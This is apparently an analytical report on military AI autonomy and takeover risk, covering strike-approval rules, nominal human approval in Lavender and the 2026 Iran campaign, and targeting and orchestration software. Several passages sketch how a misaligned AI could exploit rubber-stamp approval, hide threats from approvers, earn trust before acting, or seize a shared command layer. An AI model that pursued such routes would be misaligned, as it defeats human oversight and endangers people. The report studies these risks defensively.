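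Some of this disagreement is probably about words. Bondar and Mande describe genuine autonomy as giving a machine a goal and letting it plan its route, navigate without GPS, find the target and choose how to strike. The Pentagon's definition requires only that the weapon select and engage targets once someone has switched it on. A drone that flew a preset route and dived at the first object resembling a truck would meet the Pentagon's definition but not theirs. The difference in definitions doesn't explain their later sentence, which seems to be an inconsistency.

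In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, another Washington think tank, reported that both armies had struggled to use machine-learning drones at the front and had turned instead to drones guided through fiber-optic cable. It described footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked onto an armored vehicle, then swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris.

That evidence is now old for this field, and more recent finds suggest progress. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators recovered an Nvidia computer module from the wreckage of a Russian drone, with its object-recognition software unencrypted and still readable. Investigators can learn from software like this what a drone was able to recognize, but not necessarily whether an operator had already picked the target.

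Which account of the V2U is right matters little for takeover risk. Even on the more alarming account, the drone has something like area approval for a single flight, which ends when the drone explodes. A much stronger sign of takeover risk would be Russian commanders letting software decide when to launch V2Us and where to send them, with no end date.

### Ukraine's test and Ukraine's ban

The clearest reported case of approving an area rather than each strike comes from Ukraine. *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, published by the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, summarizes what drone manufacturer Oleksandr Kokhanovsky told New Scientist about a test two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometers toward the area around Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then switched to "Terminator mode," in which an AI model searched for targets by itself. "Whatever is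 found there, in this particular area, will be dead," Kokhanovsky said. The drones reportedly killed several Russian soldiers and destroyed a truck.

Kokhanovsky makes drones, and Ukraine has not confirmed the test. If the account is accurate, the order was broader than the Pentagon's "particular formation" because it covered anything the software found. But it applied only to a small area and lasted for one short flight.

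Ukraine's rules now reportedly forbid this kind of attack, but accounts differ on how much they forbid. Small Wars Journal describes a ban on AI in the final stage of intercepting any target. dev.ua, citing defense industry sources, says the ban covers the final stage of attacks on enemy personnel. Tom's Hardware also describes a ban on fully autonomous final targeting of humans. The narrower version seems more likely, because dev.ua also mentions Ukrainian interceptors that shoot down Russian Shahed drones autonomously, and reports from 2023 of AI drones that attacked vehicles without human help. A ban covering every target would make all of that illegal. If the narrower version is right, the same unit could need a human decision to attack a soldier but not to attack a truck that may well be carrying soldiers.

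Officials describe their aim as speed. Danylo Tsvok, who leads the defense ministry's work on AI, told the Associated Press in April 2026 that "it's not about reaching 100% autonomy." In June a senior Ukrainian military official predicted a "paradigm shift" as AI becomes part of weapons networks and speeds up decisions, according to Reuters' *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026). Both statements are consistent with approving each engagement, approving strikes across a whole area, or anything in between.

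How long the restriction lasts may depend on the reason for it. An interview in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* presents human confirmation more as a safety measure than an ethical one. Recognition software had labeled a Ukrainian soldier as Russian, and although nobody died, the people who saw the mistake concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine. The interviewee added that Ukraine won't stop anyone from developing autonomous weapons in the meantime. A restriction based on error rates gets weaker as the software improves, unlike one based on a moral objection to machines killing people.

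Tom's Hardware reports that, according to officials at the press conference where Kokhanovsky spoke, Ukraine's government was discussing with defense companies how to relax these rules. If it did, units might not need new drones. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian AI software that comes in separate modules, each a compact chip and sometimes a camera, which fit both small and long-range drones. Lifting the ban would probably move Ukraine to area approval for attacks on people, a serious change in how it fights but still two steps below standing authority.

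### The Pentagon's "always in the loop" statement

In a June 2026 statement, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that department policies include "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions." The official also made a different claim, that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities."

The directive does not require human approval for each strike. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment," which a commander could exercise at any stage, including when granting standing authority. The requirement that weapons finish their attacks within an intended time and area comes closest to preventing permanent permission, but the commander sets both limits.

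The word "critical" makes the official's first claim easier to defend but hard to test, because it leaves room to say that some decisions do not need a person. Someone who thinks launching a swarm is a critical decision, but the swarm's choice of individual tanks is not, could honestly describe area approval as keeping a human in the loop.

Other American officials have been more specific, and they disagree. In February 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a government symposium that it was probably no longer possible to involve a person in every decision a machine makes (The Washington Times, 2024). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Middle East during the war with Iran, wrote in a March 2026 post that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). Cooper's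 promise deserves some weight because a combatant commander can write it into the rules of engagement, but a later commander could remove it.

In its new targeting doctrine, the Pentagon may be anticipating strikes that no human approves individually. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) quotes the version approved in April as covering "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." If "actions" includes attacks, the human monitor could object to an attack but would not have to authorize it. This is weak evidence, because Wondrasek writes for a software company's blog and relies on Bloomberg's account of a text that the Pentagon has not released. Wondrasek also describes the human as supervising "AI-generated target recommendations," which would be a much smaller change, because someone must still accept a recommendation.

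American allies use similarly flexible language. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, cites "appropriate human oversight" as the British standard and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" as NATO's. An army could move from approving each strike to approving an area without changing any of these phrases. The Senate's defense bill would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law for planning attacks, but NOTUS reports that the text doesn't specify what that judgment would involve. The phrases to look for here are more mundane, such as "until further notice" or "without further authorization."

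### Telling an alarming rule from a routine one

Many armed forces already let machines fire without approval for each shot, mostly in defense. Automatic missile defense on ships is the classic example, and Ukraine's Shahed interceptors are a recent one. dev.ua also mentions a Polish-Ukrainian turret that fires nets at small drones without human intervention. Commanders may give such systems standing authority to fire for as long as the threat lasts.

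Counting every rule that drops approval for each strike would make the sign nearly useless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of militaries with takeover-relevant delegation have such a rule, and so do 90% of the others. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so finding the rule would raise a 10% estimate that a military has such delegation to only about 10.5%. Now suppose an observer counts only open-ended rules for attacks over a wide area by a general-purpose AI, and that 30% of militaries with such delegation have them, compared with 2% of the others. The ratio is then 15, and finding such a rule would raise the same estimate to about 63%. However, this narrower sign would be absent in 70% of the militaries with takeover-relevant delegation.

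Four features do most of the work in separating the two kinds of rule.

Offensive use matters because a system that attacks can choose the place and time, while a defensive system responds to attacks. The distinction is not perfect, since an AI that controlled air defenses across a whole country could shoot down aircraft the government sent to bomb the AI's data center.

An AI could reach more of its potential opponents if the rules let it attack over a larger area. It could reach very few if it may fire only at things approaching one ship, but permission to attack along an entire front could cover thousands of weapons.

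If the rules have no expiry date, nobody has to decide whether to continue them. Even a routine weekly renewal would give people a regular chance to notice that something was wrong.

The most important feature for takeover risk is control by a general-purpose model, because narrow recognition software with the same authority would only strike what it recognizes. Rules of engagement are also least likely to mention this feature, since they may name a system without describing its software.

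| Case | Offensive | Wide area | No expiry | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptors that shoot down Shaheds | No | Depends on how many there are | Possibly | No sign of it |
| Ukraine's reported Terminator test | Yes | No | No, one flight | No sign of it |
| V2U, on the more alarming account | Yes | No | No, one flight | No sign of it |
| A gun that fires at any movement near a border | Mostly no | No | Yes | No |
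| An AI agent with leave to attack enemy armor along a whole front until further notice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row is hypothetical, and no public evidence shows that any military has issued such an order. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman described a weapon similar to the border gun to Schogol, a reporter for Task & Purpose. It fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. Coffman said that America's adversaries are developing such weapons, and named China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as countries that aim to replace humans with AI. Even if he is right, such a gun can't plan to stay in power, though it is a danger to anyone who walks past it.

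The word "approval" causes some false alarms. In November 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued guidance meant to speed up approvals for weapons that destroy drones. Vincent (2026) explains in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that these approvals are for buying and fielding the weapons. They don't affect who must approve a shot.

Defensive rules still deserve some attention because they can expand to cover more targets. An army might begin by letting software shoot down incoming drones at any hour, with no end date. Since that doesn't stop the next wave, the army might also let the software attack the crews launching the drones, and later the trucks that supply them. Each addition would look like a sensible extension of self-defense.

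## When a human approves but no longer decides

An army can require a person to approve every strike and still let software decide. Approval is nominal when the person giving it lacks the time, information or freedom to refuse. An army with nominal approval is formally on the strictest step of the approval ladder, but not in practice.

A misaligned AI in that army could get a strike approved by recommending it, and the order would carry an officer's name, so other people would be less likely to question it. Nominal approval still offers some protection, because an officer who approves strikes on enemy missile launchers without checking them would probably refuse one on a barracks in the capital. But the officer can refuse only what appears on the screen, so approval offers no protection if the software leaves a threat off the list or ranks it last.

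### Five tests

The easiest test to state is how much time the approver has for each decision. No minimum fits every case, because a ship's crew that has trained for years to make one choice may make it properly in seconds. It is fairer to compare the time an approver gets with the time the same check takes when nobody is in a hurry.

Extra time to review a recommendation helps little if all of the approver's information comes through the system that made it. An officer may learn less from an hour of rereading the software's summary than from a minute of independent live video.

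The refusal rate means little without the system's error rate, because officers have no reason to refuse good recommendations. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them are wrong, and officers refuse 10. Even if all 10 refusals were correct, officers approved 90 wrong recommendations. An army could measure what share of errors its officers catch by slipping known mistakes into the queue, as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons.

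Even small penalties for refusing can matter. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written explanation to a colonel, tired people will approve. Harsher penalties, such as a bad performance report, would presumably have more effect.

The last test is whether the unit could keep operating without the system. If an officer has no other way to find targets, they can only accept the software's list or do nothing.

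Human approval could become a formality if the person approving has too little time, has no independent information, or faces a heavy penalty for refusing. A low refusal rate is more a symptom of this than a cause. Being unable to work without the system makes the other problems harder to fix.

### Lavender

The best-known account of nominal approval comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the publications +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli military was using an AI-based system called Lavender to identify people to kill (Fortune, 2024). According to passages reprinted in Longreads (2024), the army had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects and, early in the war, let officers adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why it had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about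 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The same source, identified as B. in Common Dreams, also said the check took "just a few seconds."

At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 180 targets in an hour. The investigation put Lavender's error rate at 10%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), so about 18 of those 180 would be the wrong person. Checking the target's sex would catch one of these mistakes only if the wrong person was a woman.

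The Israeli military replied that the system's output was only advisory and that humans still made the key decisions. That does not really answer the claim, because the output would still formally be advisory even if officers accepted it in 20 seconds.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives a better reason for doubt. It calls the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect," citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, and attributes the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. This appears in a footnote to a paper about something else and rests on one newspaper's reporting. But +972 also relied on unnamed sources, so the 20-second figure should count as disputed.

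The later account doesn't necessarily mean that the officer at the screen makes the decision. If commanders set a confidence level and officers approve everyone above it, a person is still in charge, but nobody judges each case. The human decision is the choice of level, which commanders make once for thousands of people.

On either account, Lavender itself poses little takeover risk. It sorted people by how likely they were to be militants and had no apparent means of pursuing goals of its own. It matters here because, if +972's sources are right, officers were approving its outputs in name only within months, and they could carry that habit over to a more general system.

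### A thousand targets in a day

The US military struck about 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign, a figure that Vision of Humanity attributes to US Central Command. Experts cited by RTÉ put this at roughly twice the scale of the 2003 "Shock and Awe" assault on Iraq. In September, critics at a hearing in Washington warned that targeting may now move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

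AI clearly had a large part in the campaign. The military confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). The Decoder, summarizing The Washington Post and The Guardian, reports that Anthropic's model Claude worked inside the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir. The system reportedly suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them, gave their coordinates, recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for a strike. The legal assessments are the most worrying for an approver's access to independent information, because the target, the weapon and the legal opinion could all come from one source. The reports do not establish how often that happened, or whether military lawyers checked the software's reasoning.

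The pace of 1,000 targets in a day does not by itself prove that nobody was really deciding, because the time available for each decision depends on how many teams were approving targets. A single team working around the clock would have had about 86 seconds per target, while ten teams working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes.

| Teams approving in parallel | Time per target on the first day (1,000 targets) | Average over the first 38 days (13,000 targets) |
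|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 3.5 hours |

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House accounting for the total of 13,000. The numbers of teams are invented. The table assumes that teams worked around the clock and approved each target separately. Even in the table's worst case, approvers would have had four times as long for each target as the disputed 20 seconds in Gaza.

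The first-day figure also counts targets by when they were hit, not when they were approved. Planners could have approved many of them before the war, because targets such as air bases don't move. If ten teams had worked ten hours a day for the preceding 30 days, they could have spent three hours on each of the 1,000 targets. They might have had only a few minutes to review a mobile launcher that appeared on the first day, and an average would hide that. Without staffing figures, the pace of strikes therefore shows little about how much time people spent reviewing each target.

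Some staffing figures exist, but none is quite the right measure. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven and 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. If everyone worked a 12-hour shift and each cell handled 1,000 targets a day, the older cell would have had 24 hours of human work per target and the newer one about 14 minutes. Most of the hours eliminated could have been clerical work that software does well.

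Outsiders can learn more from cuts to the staff whose job is to object. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that Central Command's civilian harm team went from 10 people to one. If the team had to review 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift, that cut would leave 43 seconds of staff time per target instead of about 7 minutes. This gives only a sense of scale, because it is unclear whether the team ever reviewed every target.

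In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the wider civilian protection program in 2025 and lowered the level of authorization needed for lethal force. The lower level lets more people approve strikes, which gives each of them more time, but a junior officer may find it harder to say no. The administration also fired inspectors general, according to current and former officials Allam interviewed, which leaves fewer places to take a complaint.

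The Pentagon was cutting ties with Anthropic when the war began, but a Washington Post report carried by The News International (2026) said the AI tool the military was using could be difficult to give up. Responsible Statecraft cited sources who said Claude would stay in use until the Pentagon found a replacement. This suggests that the military relied more on this kind of tool than on Anthropic in particular, and that it would still rely on such a tool after switching to another company's model.

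### The school in Minab

On February 28, at least one US missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The strike killed at least 165 civilians, many of them children, according to Michigan Public (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

Many people immediately blamed AI for the strike, but later reporting mostly points to other causes. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites news reports that a preliminary US inquiry found that the United States was responsible and that the strike relied on outdated targeting data. KEYT reports that the military believed the site was a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and that an official said the failures went back years. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people, and Lawfare blamed how the Pentagon selects targets. The Associated Press (2026)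 reported that the administration had not formally released its findings more than 120 days after the strike.

The strike is weak evidence that human approval was nominal. A false record can mislead a careful officer as easily as a careless one, so the same disaster could have happened whether or not a human really made the decision.

Human approval is a stronger check when the officer has information independent of the software's. If a database lists a school as a naval base, and both the software and the officer consult that database, the officer can review the file carefully and still agree with the software. According to The Decoder's account of a Los Angeles Times investigation, the military missed a note identifying the building as a school. Some targeting experts now suggest automatically comparing targeting data with public services such as Google Maps and flagging discrepancies for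 a person to examine. This additional software would make human approval more meaningful.

### What experiments have found

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable. Both would undermine human approval, but only automation bias makes it a formality.

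*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly obscured picture. In most test rounds, they then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in training.

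People who knew a little about AI deferred to it most. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Confidence also mattered, as participants who got every practice round right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. These differences are modest, and switching isn't always a mistake, since some of the advice was correct.

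Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages seem to include trials where the AI was right. Among only the trials where the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice in an estimated 8.3% and civilians in 18.2%.

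The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably misleading as evidence that distrust is the bigger problem. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, roughly the number of easy rounds in which they would have received any AI advice. So the "rejections" probably include many cases where the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

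The West Point result is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that training caused the difference. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. The researchers still found a gap after adjusting for practice scores and AI background, but they acknowledge that they can't prove what caused it.

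Laboratory experiments can show that a bias exists and what makes it stronger, but they are much less useful for estimating how often a trained officer would approve a bad strike. The cadets made ten choices in about 12 minutes, with no commander waiting and no lives at stake, whereas an officer in a war may make hundreds in a week. The AI was also wrong about half the time, far more often than any army would tolerate. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An AI that gave good advice for months could therefore receive less scrutiny than one that kept making mistakes, and a misaligned AI could take advantage of this by giving good advice until scrutiny fell.

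Accidents show that trained crews can trust an automated system too much or too little. In 2003, two accidents involving the Patriot air defense system killed three people, partly because crews customarily defaulted to its automated settings, according to Horowitz and Kahn. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the correct identification made by the ship's computer, according to Kahn and colleagues.

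The experiments also leave out mistakes of omission, in which a person does nothing because the system raised no alarm. This is a serious gap for takeover risk, because hiding something from an approver may be easier than getting approval for something strange.

Studies of people approving language models' recommendations in military tasks are hard to find, even though armies are now adopting these models. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested three models without human approvers. Across 90 simulated crises, all three chose some civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. Those models are now old, but the gap between them suggests that a software change an officer never noticed could make the officer's task several times harder.

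It is unclear whether people would trust a language model more or less than the algorithm in the aircraft test. That algorithm gave its answer without reasons, while a language model can argue for its recommendation. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which some kinds of explanation made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. An experiment with serving officers, using a model that explained its recommendations and was rarely wrong, would be more informative than another survey of students.

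### Which figures would reveal it

Outsiders usually can't see nominal approval while it is happening. Official assurances that humans make the final decision are almost no help, because they are formally true whether those humans study each target or click through a list. Strike totals are only slightly more useful, for the reasons in the table above.

A few ordinary management figures would reveal much more. The number of people authorized to approve strikes on each shift and the number of recommendations they handled would give the average time per decision. The military should also publish the shortest times, since the rushed cases matter most. The share of recommendations that officers refused would be informative if the military also published the system's error rate or, better, the share of planted mistakes that officers caught. Results from exercises with the software switched off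 would show whether the unit could work without it.

A military could reasonably want to hide from an enemy how fast it can strike. Annual totals released a year late would reveal little about that, and a legislature could see the rest in private. The Senate's defense bill does not seem to require this much disclosure. NOTUS reports that it would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. Targeting software that sends its recommendations to a human for approval might not count as an autonomous weapon, and an incident report would not have to include how often the human refuses them.

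Penalties for refusing are the hardest to measure, because an officer who fears them may never refuse and so never be penalized. Testimony from people who did the job is probably the best available evidence, but it tends to come late. The Lavender investigation, which described how officers worked early in the war in Gaza, was published about six months after the war began.

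## Software agents that assign tasks to many weapons

The second sign is an AI agent with standing authority to plan tasks and assign them to many weapons in pursuit of a goal. An army can have the capability without granting the authority, or the reverse. It could own an agent able to do this but require approval before it acts, or it could stop requiring approval for each strike while its software does little more than draw maps. An army that had such an agent, built on a general-purpose model, and let it act without approval for each strike would meet at least three of the five conditions for takeover-relevant delegation.

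Officials and journalists use "orchestration," "battle management" and "AI targeting" for programs that do very different things. Most fall into four kinds, only one of which is the sign this section covers.

### One order through four kinds of software

Suppose a commander orders a brigade to keep enemy armor off a bridge. The brigade has 40 attack drones, and a scout drone has just filmed three tanks on the river road.

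A merged display shows the tanks, the brigade's own drones and the nearby troops on one map. An officer looks at the map, decides to attack, picks three drones and radios their crews.

A recommender also proposes which weapon to send to each target, such as drone 14 to the first tank because that drone is closest and has enough battery. The officer accepts or changes these pairings, then radios the crews as before.

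A dispatcher sends the orders itself. The officer clicks "approve," and the coordinates go straight to the drones.

An agent receives the commander's goal and decides how to achieve it. It sends two drones to watch the road and three more to attack the tanks. When it detects that one tank is still moving, it sends another drone. It holds the remaining 34 back in case more tanks come. The commander can watch on a screen, but the agent acts without waiting for approval.

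| Step | Merged display | Recommender | Dispatcher | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which tanks to attack | Officer | Software proposes, officer decides | Software proposes, officer decides | Software |
| Match a drone to each tank | Officer | Software proposes, officer decides | Software proposes, officer decides | Software |
| Approve the attack | Officer | Officer | Officer | Nobody, after the first order |
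| Send the order | Officer | Officer | Software | Software |
| Decide what to do next | Officer | Officer | Officer | Software |

The officer's approval disappears only in the last column, but a dispatcher can already remove another safeguard, the conversation between the officer and the drone crews. Under the first two kinds of software, the officer speaks to the crews, and a crew told to attack its own headquarters would ask questions. Without that conversation, the officer has to trust that the drones receive the order shown on the screen. Engineers can reduce this risk by having the officer's device digitally sign the exact coordinates, so that a drone rejects any altered order. This works only if the software cannot use the officer's signing key.

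Turning a dispatcher into an agent may only require changing a setting. If a program plans a whole operation but asks an officer to approve each strike, removing the approval step might take one line in a configuration file. Approval also tends to cover only strikes, so an agent might still be free to move drones, recharge them or send them to look at something 30 kilometers away. In a takeover, moving the drones out of the way at the right moment could be as useful as attacking with them.

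Software that assigns tasks to many weapons can be quite simple. A scheduling program, for example, could reassign drones every few seconds by solving an equation. Such software is a sign of takeover risk only if it can plan beyond the task its designers had in mind, which in practice probably means it runs on a general-purpose model.

### Is targeting software a weapon?

In the CSIS paper on defining autonomy, Bondar and Mande argue from four premises that the Pentagon should treat some of this software as an autonomous weapon in its own right.

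1. Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon by its function, which is to select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition does not depend on what the system is made of.
2. Orchestration software can select and engage targets in this sense, and will soon do so with no operator in the loop.
3. When it does, the decision to strike happens in the software, and the drone only carries it out.
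4. Rules on testing and accountability should apply where that decision happens.

They conclude that the definition should cover any agent that can select and engage targets on its own once activated, whether it is built into a munition or is software that commands one.

The first premise is correct, but it makes the conclusion less radical than it sounds. If systems are classified by function, a program and the drones it commands arguably already form an autonomous weapon system once the operator is no longer involved. Bondar and Mande reply that people still take the category to mean the drone. They have a point, because a contractor could argue that a program on a headquarters server falls under the directive's exemption for systems that are not weapons. A new definition would remove the ambiguity before anyone had a reason to exploit it.

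The second premise is mostly a forecast. In the typical Ukrainian or Russian mission that Bondar and Mande describe, a commander still decides whether to attack, and they say the main American system cannot yet run large numbers of drones. They may well be right about "soon," but they name no fielded software that selects targets and sends weapons to strike them without a person's approval.

One objection to the third premise is that the commander who ordered the brigade to hold the bridge made the lethal decision, and the agent only filled in details. This is fair if the agent attacks three tanks on one road in one afternoon. It becomes less convincing as the goal gets vaguer and the agent has more ways to pursue it, because a commander who orders software to "win the campaign" has decided very little about who will die.

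The fourth premise has a practical problem because software changes between reviews. Officials review a missile before development and again before fielding, and it stays more or less the same in between. But Travis Metz, who manages the Pentagon's program for buying small attack drones, told senators that companies might retrain the models inside the drones "on a nightly or weekly basis," according to the transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026). A panel of senior officials couldn't approve every version, but it could approve limits that hold for all versions, such as a ban on releasing a weapon without an officer's signature, and require a new review if anyone wanted to change those limits.

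The proposal's scope is also unclear. Its formal definition leaves out recommenders, which cannot engage anything. But Bondar and Mande say the proposal would cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction," which could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries. The narrower version is better because it would cover the programs that matter most for takeover risk: agents, and dispatchers whose approval step someone can switch off.

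Bondar and Mande want the United States to build one government-owned layer of software that works with any company's drones in any service, so that an Army scout drone could call in a Navy munition if it was closer. Each service and manufacturer now has its own system, which they describe as a weakness. It probably is one in a war, but it also protects against a takeover, because an agent inside one company's software can't give orders to another company's drones. An agent that took over a single shared layer would control a much larger share of the armed forces.

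### What the existing systems do

Ukraine's Delta is the best-known software of this type. It began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them. According to Bondar and Mande, it has since gained ways to keep drones from colliding and to tell friend from foe, live video with AI analysis, and secure messaging. Delta takes in data from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians who report sightings through a chatbot, and it now connects with a Polish artillery system. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone, so it badly needs software like Delta.

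US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told a Senate committee that Delta joins every drone, sensor and "shooting platform" in a single network. Weapons can share a network without taking orders from it. Nearly all the functions Bondar and Mande list are those of a merged display, although they call Ukraine's orchestration layer a fielded capability. The artillery link could carry firing orders, which would make Delta partly a dispatcher, or only positions. None of the listed functions involves software that picks targets and sends drones after them.

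Russia is building an equivalent called Svod, and its drone units also use Glaz/Groza, a set of programs from civilian developers. The evidence on both is thin and supports little more than calling them displays for drone units.

Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, is the American system to watch. Project Maven began by using machine learning to find objects in drone video (WTOP News, 2026, *America 250*). In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary made Maven a program of record, which gives it a formal and lasting place in the Pentagon's plans. Since then it has spread quickly. A Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and in October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

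These numbers are weak evidence of authority over weapons. Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, so a clerk checking a budget and an officer choosing targets in Iran each count as one user. In the Iran war, Maven reportedly suggested and ranked targets and recommended weapons, which makes it a recommender. Bondar and Mande say it was built for intelligence and targeting, and that it lacks the shared picture needed to plan missions, manage airspace and run thousands of unmanned vehicles in real time.

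Maven's replacement of older systems has drawn less notice but bears more directly on takeover risk. The Pentagon's AI chief said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used for data analysis. Officers can't go back to a retired system if they lose confidence in Maven. Difficulty of withdrawal is another of the five conditions, and it increases with each system retired, even if Maven never commands a drone.

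Anduril's Lattice comes closer to commanding weapons. It can coordinate groups of the company's Altius drones under one operator, whom Anduril has described sometimes as supervising and sometimes as approving each attack. Lattice is therefore either a dispatcher or close to an agent, depending on how a unit sets it up. It works with fewer kinds of drones than the marketing suggests, since Bondar and Mande say that Lattice and its rivals each coordinate only their own maker's drones.

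Besides its Maven contract, the US Army is paying for a separate program, Next Generation Command and Control, for which the defense companies Lockheed Martin and Anduril each lead a team building prototypes. Army leaders say the purpose of AI in command is "to enable human decisions at machine speed," according to the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. That is still a goal, and the work is at the prototype stage. The most agent-like Army project is COA-GPT, a research testbed in which soldiers direct planning agents by drawing on a shared map, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. Its agents help people plan, and there is no sign that they control weapons.

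In May 2026 the Army held a hackathon at Fort Carson to get its contractors' systems to exchange data at all, so it is still some way from putting one agent in control of its whole force.

| System | What the evidence shows | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|
| Delta (Ukraine) | Merges data, separates drones, streams video, carries messages | Merged display, perhaps partly a dispatcher |
| Svod and Glaz/Groza (Russia) | Little detail; drone units use Glaz/Groza | Merged display |
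| Maven Smart System (US) | Finds and ranks targets, recommends weapons | Recommender |
| Lattice (US) | Coordinates several of Anduril's own drones under one operator | Dispatcher, or close to an agent in some settings |
| COA-GPT (US) | Helps soldiers draft plans in experiments | Recommender |

### A budget 240 times larger

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) is the Pentagon office that took over from Replicator, an earlier effort to buy drones in bulk. It received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026, and the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for the following year. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), this appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office.

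The comparison overstates how much of the spending is new. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" oversight of unmanned systems, with $53.6 billion covering "all unmanned efforts" in procurement, operations, training and upkeep. Some of that money would presumably have gone to drones anyway, through other offices. It is unclear how much, so outsiders can't tell whether real spending would grow 240-fold or by much less.

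Congress also has to approve the money the Pentagon requests. In the 2027 budget request, $350 billion depends on reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget bills, according to the Congressional Research Service. That sum includes $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy," according to the Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview*. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion through reconciliation for autonomous and robotic systems. Most of the DAWG's money therefore seems to have been uncertain two weeks into the fiscal year it was meant for.

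The Pentagon appears to want drones in very large numbers. *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department would consider how many of its most sophisticated weapons to "sacrifice" for cheap autonomous ones if reconciliation failed. Giving up a prized weapon would be good evidence of this intent.

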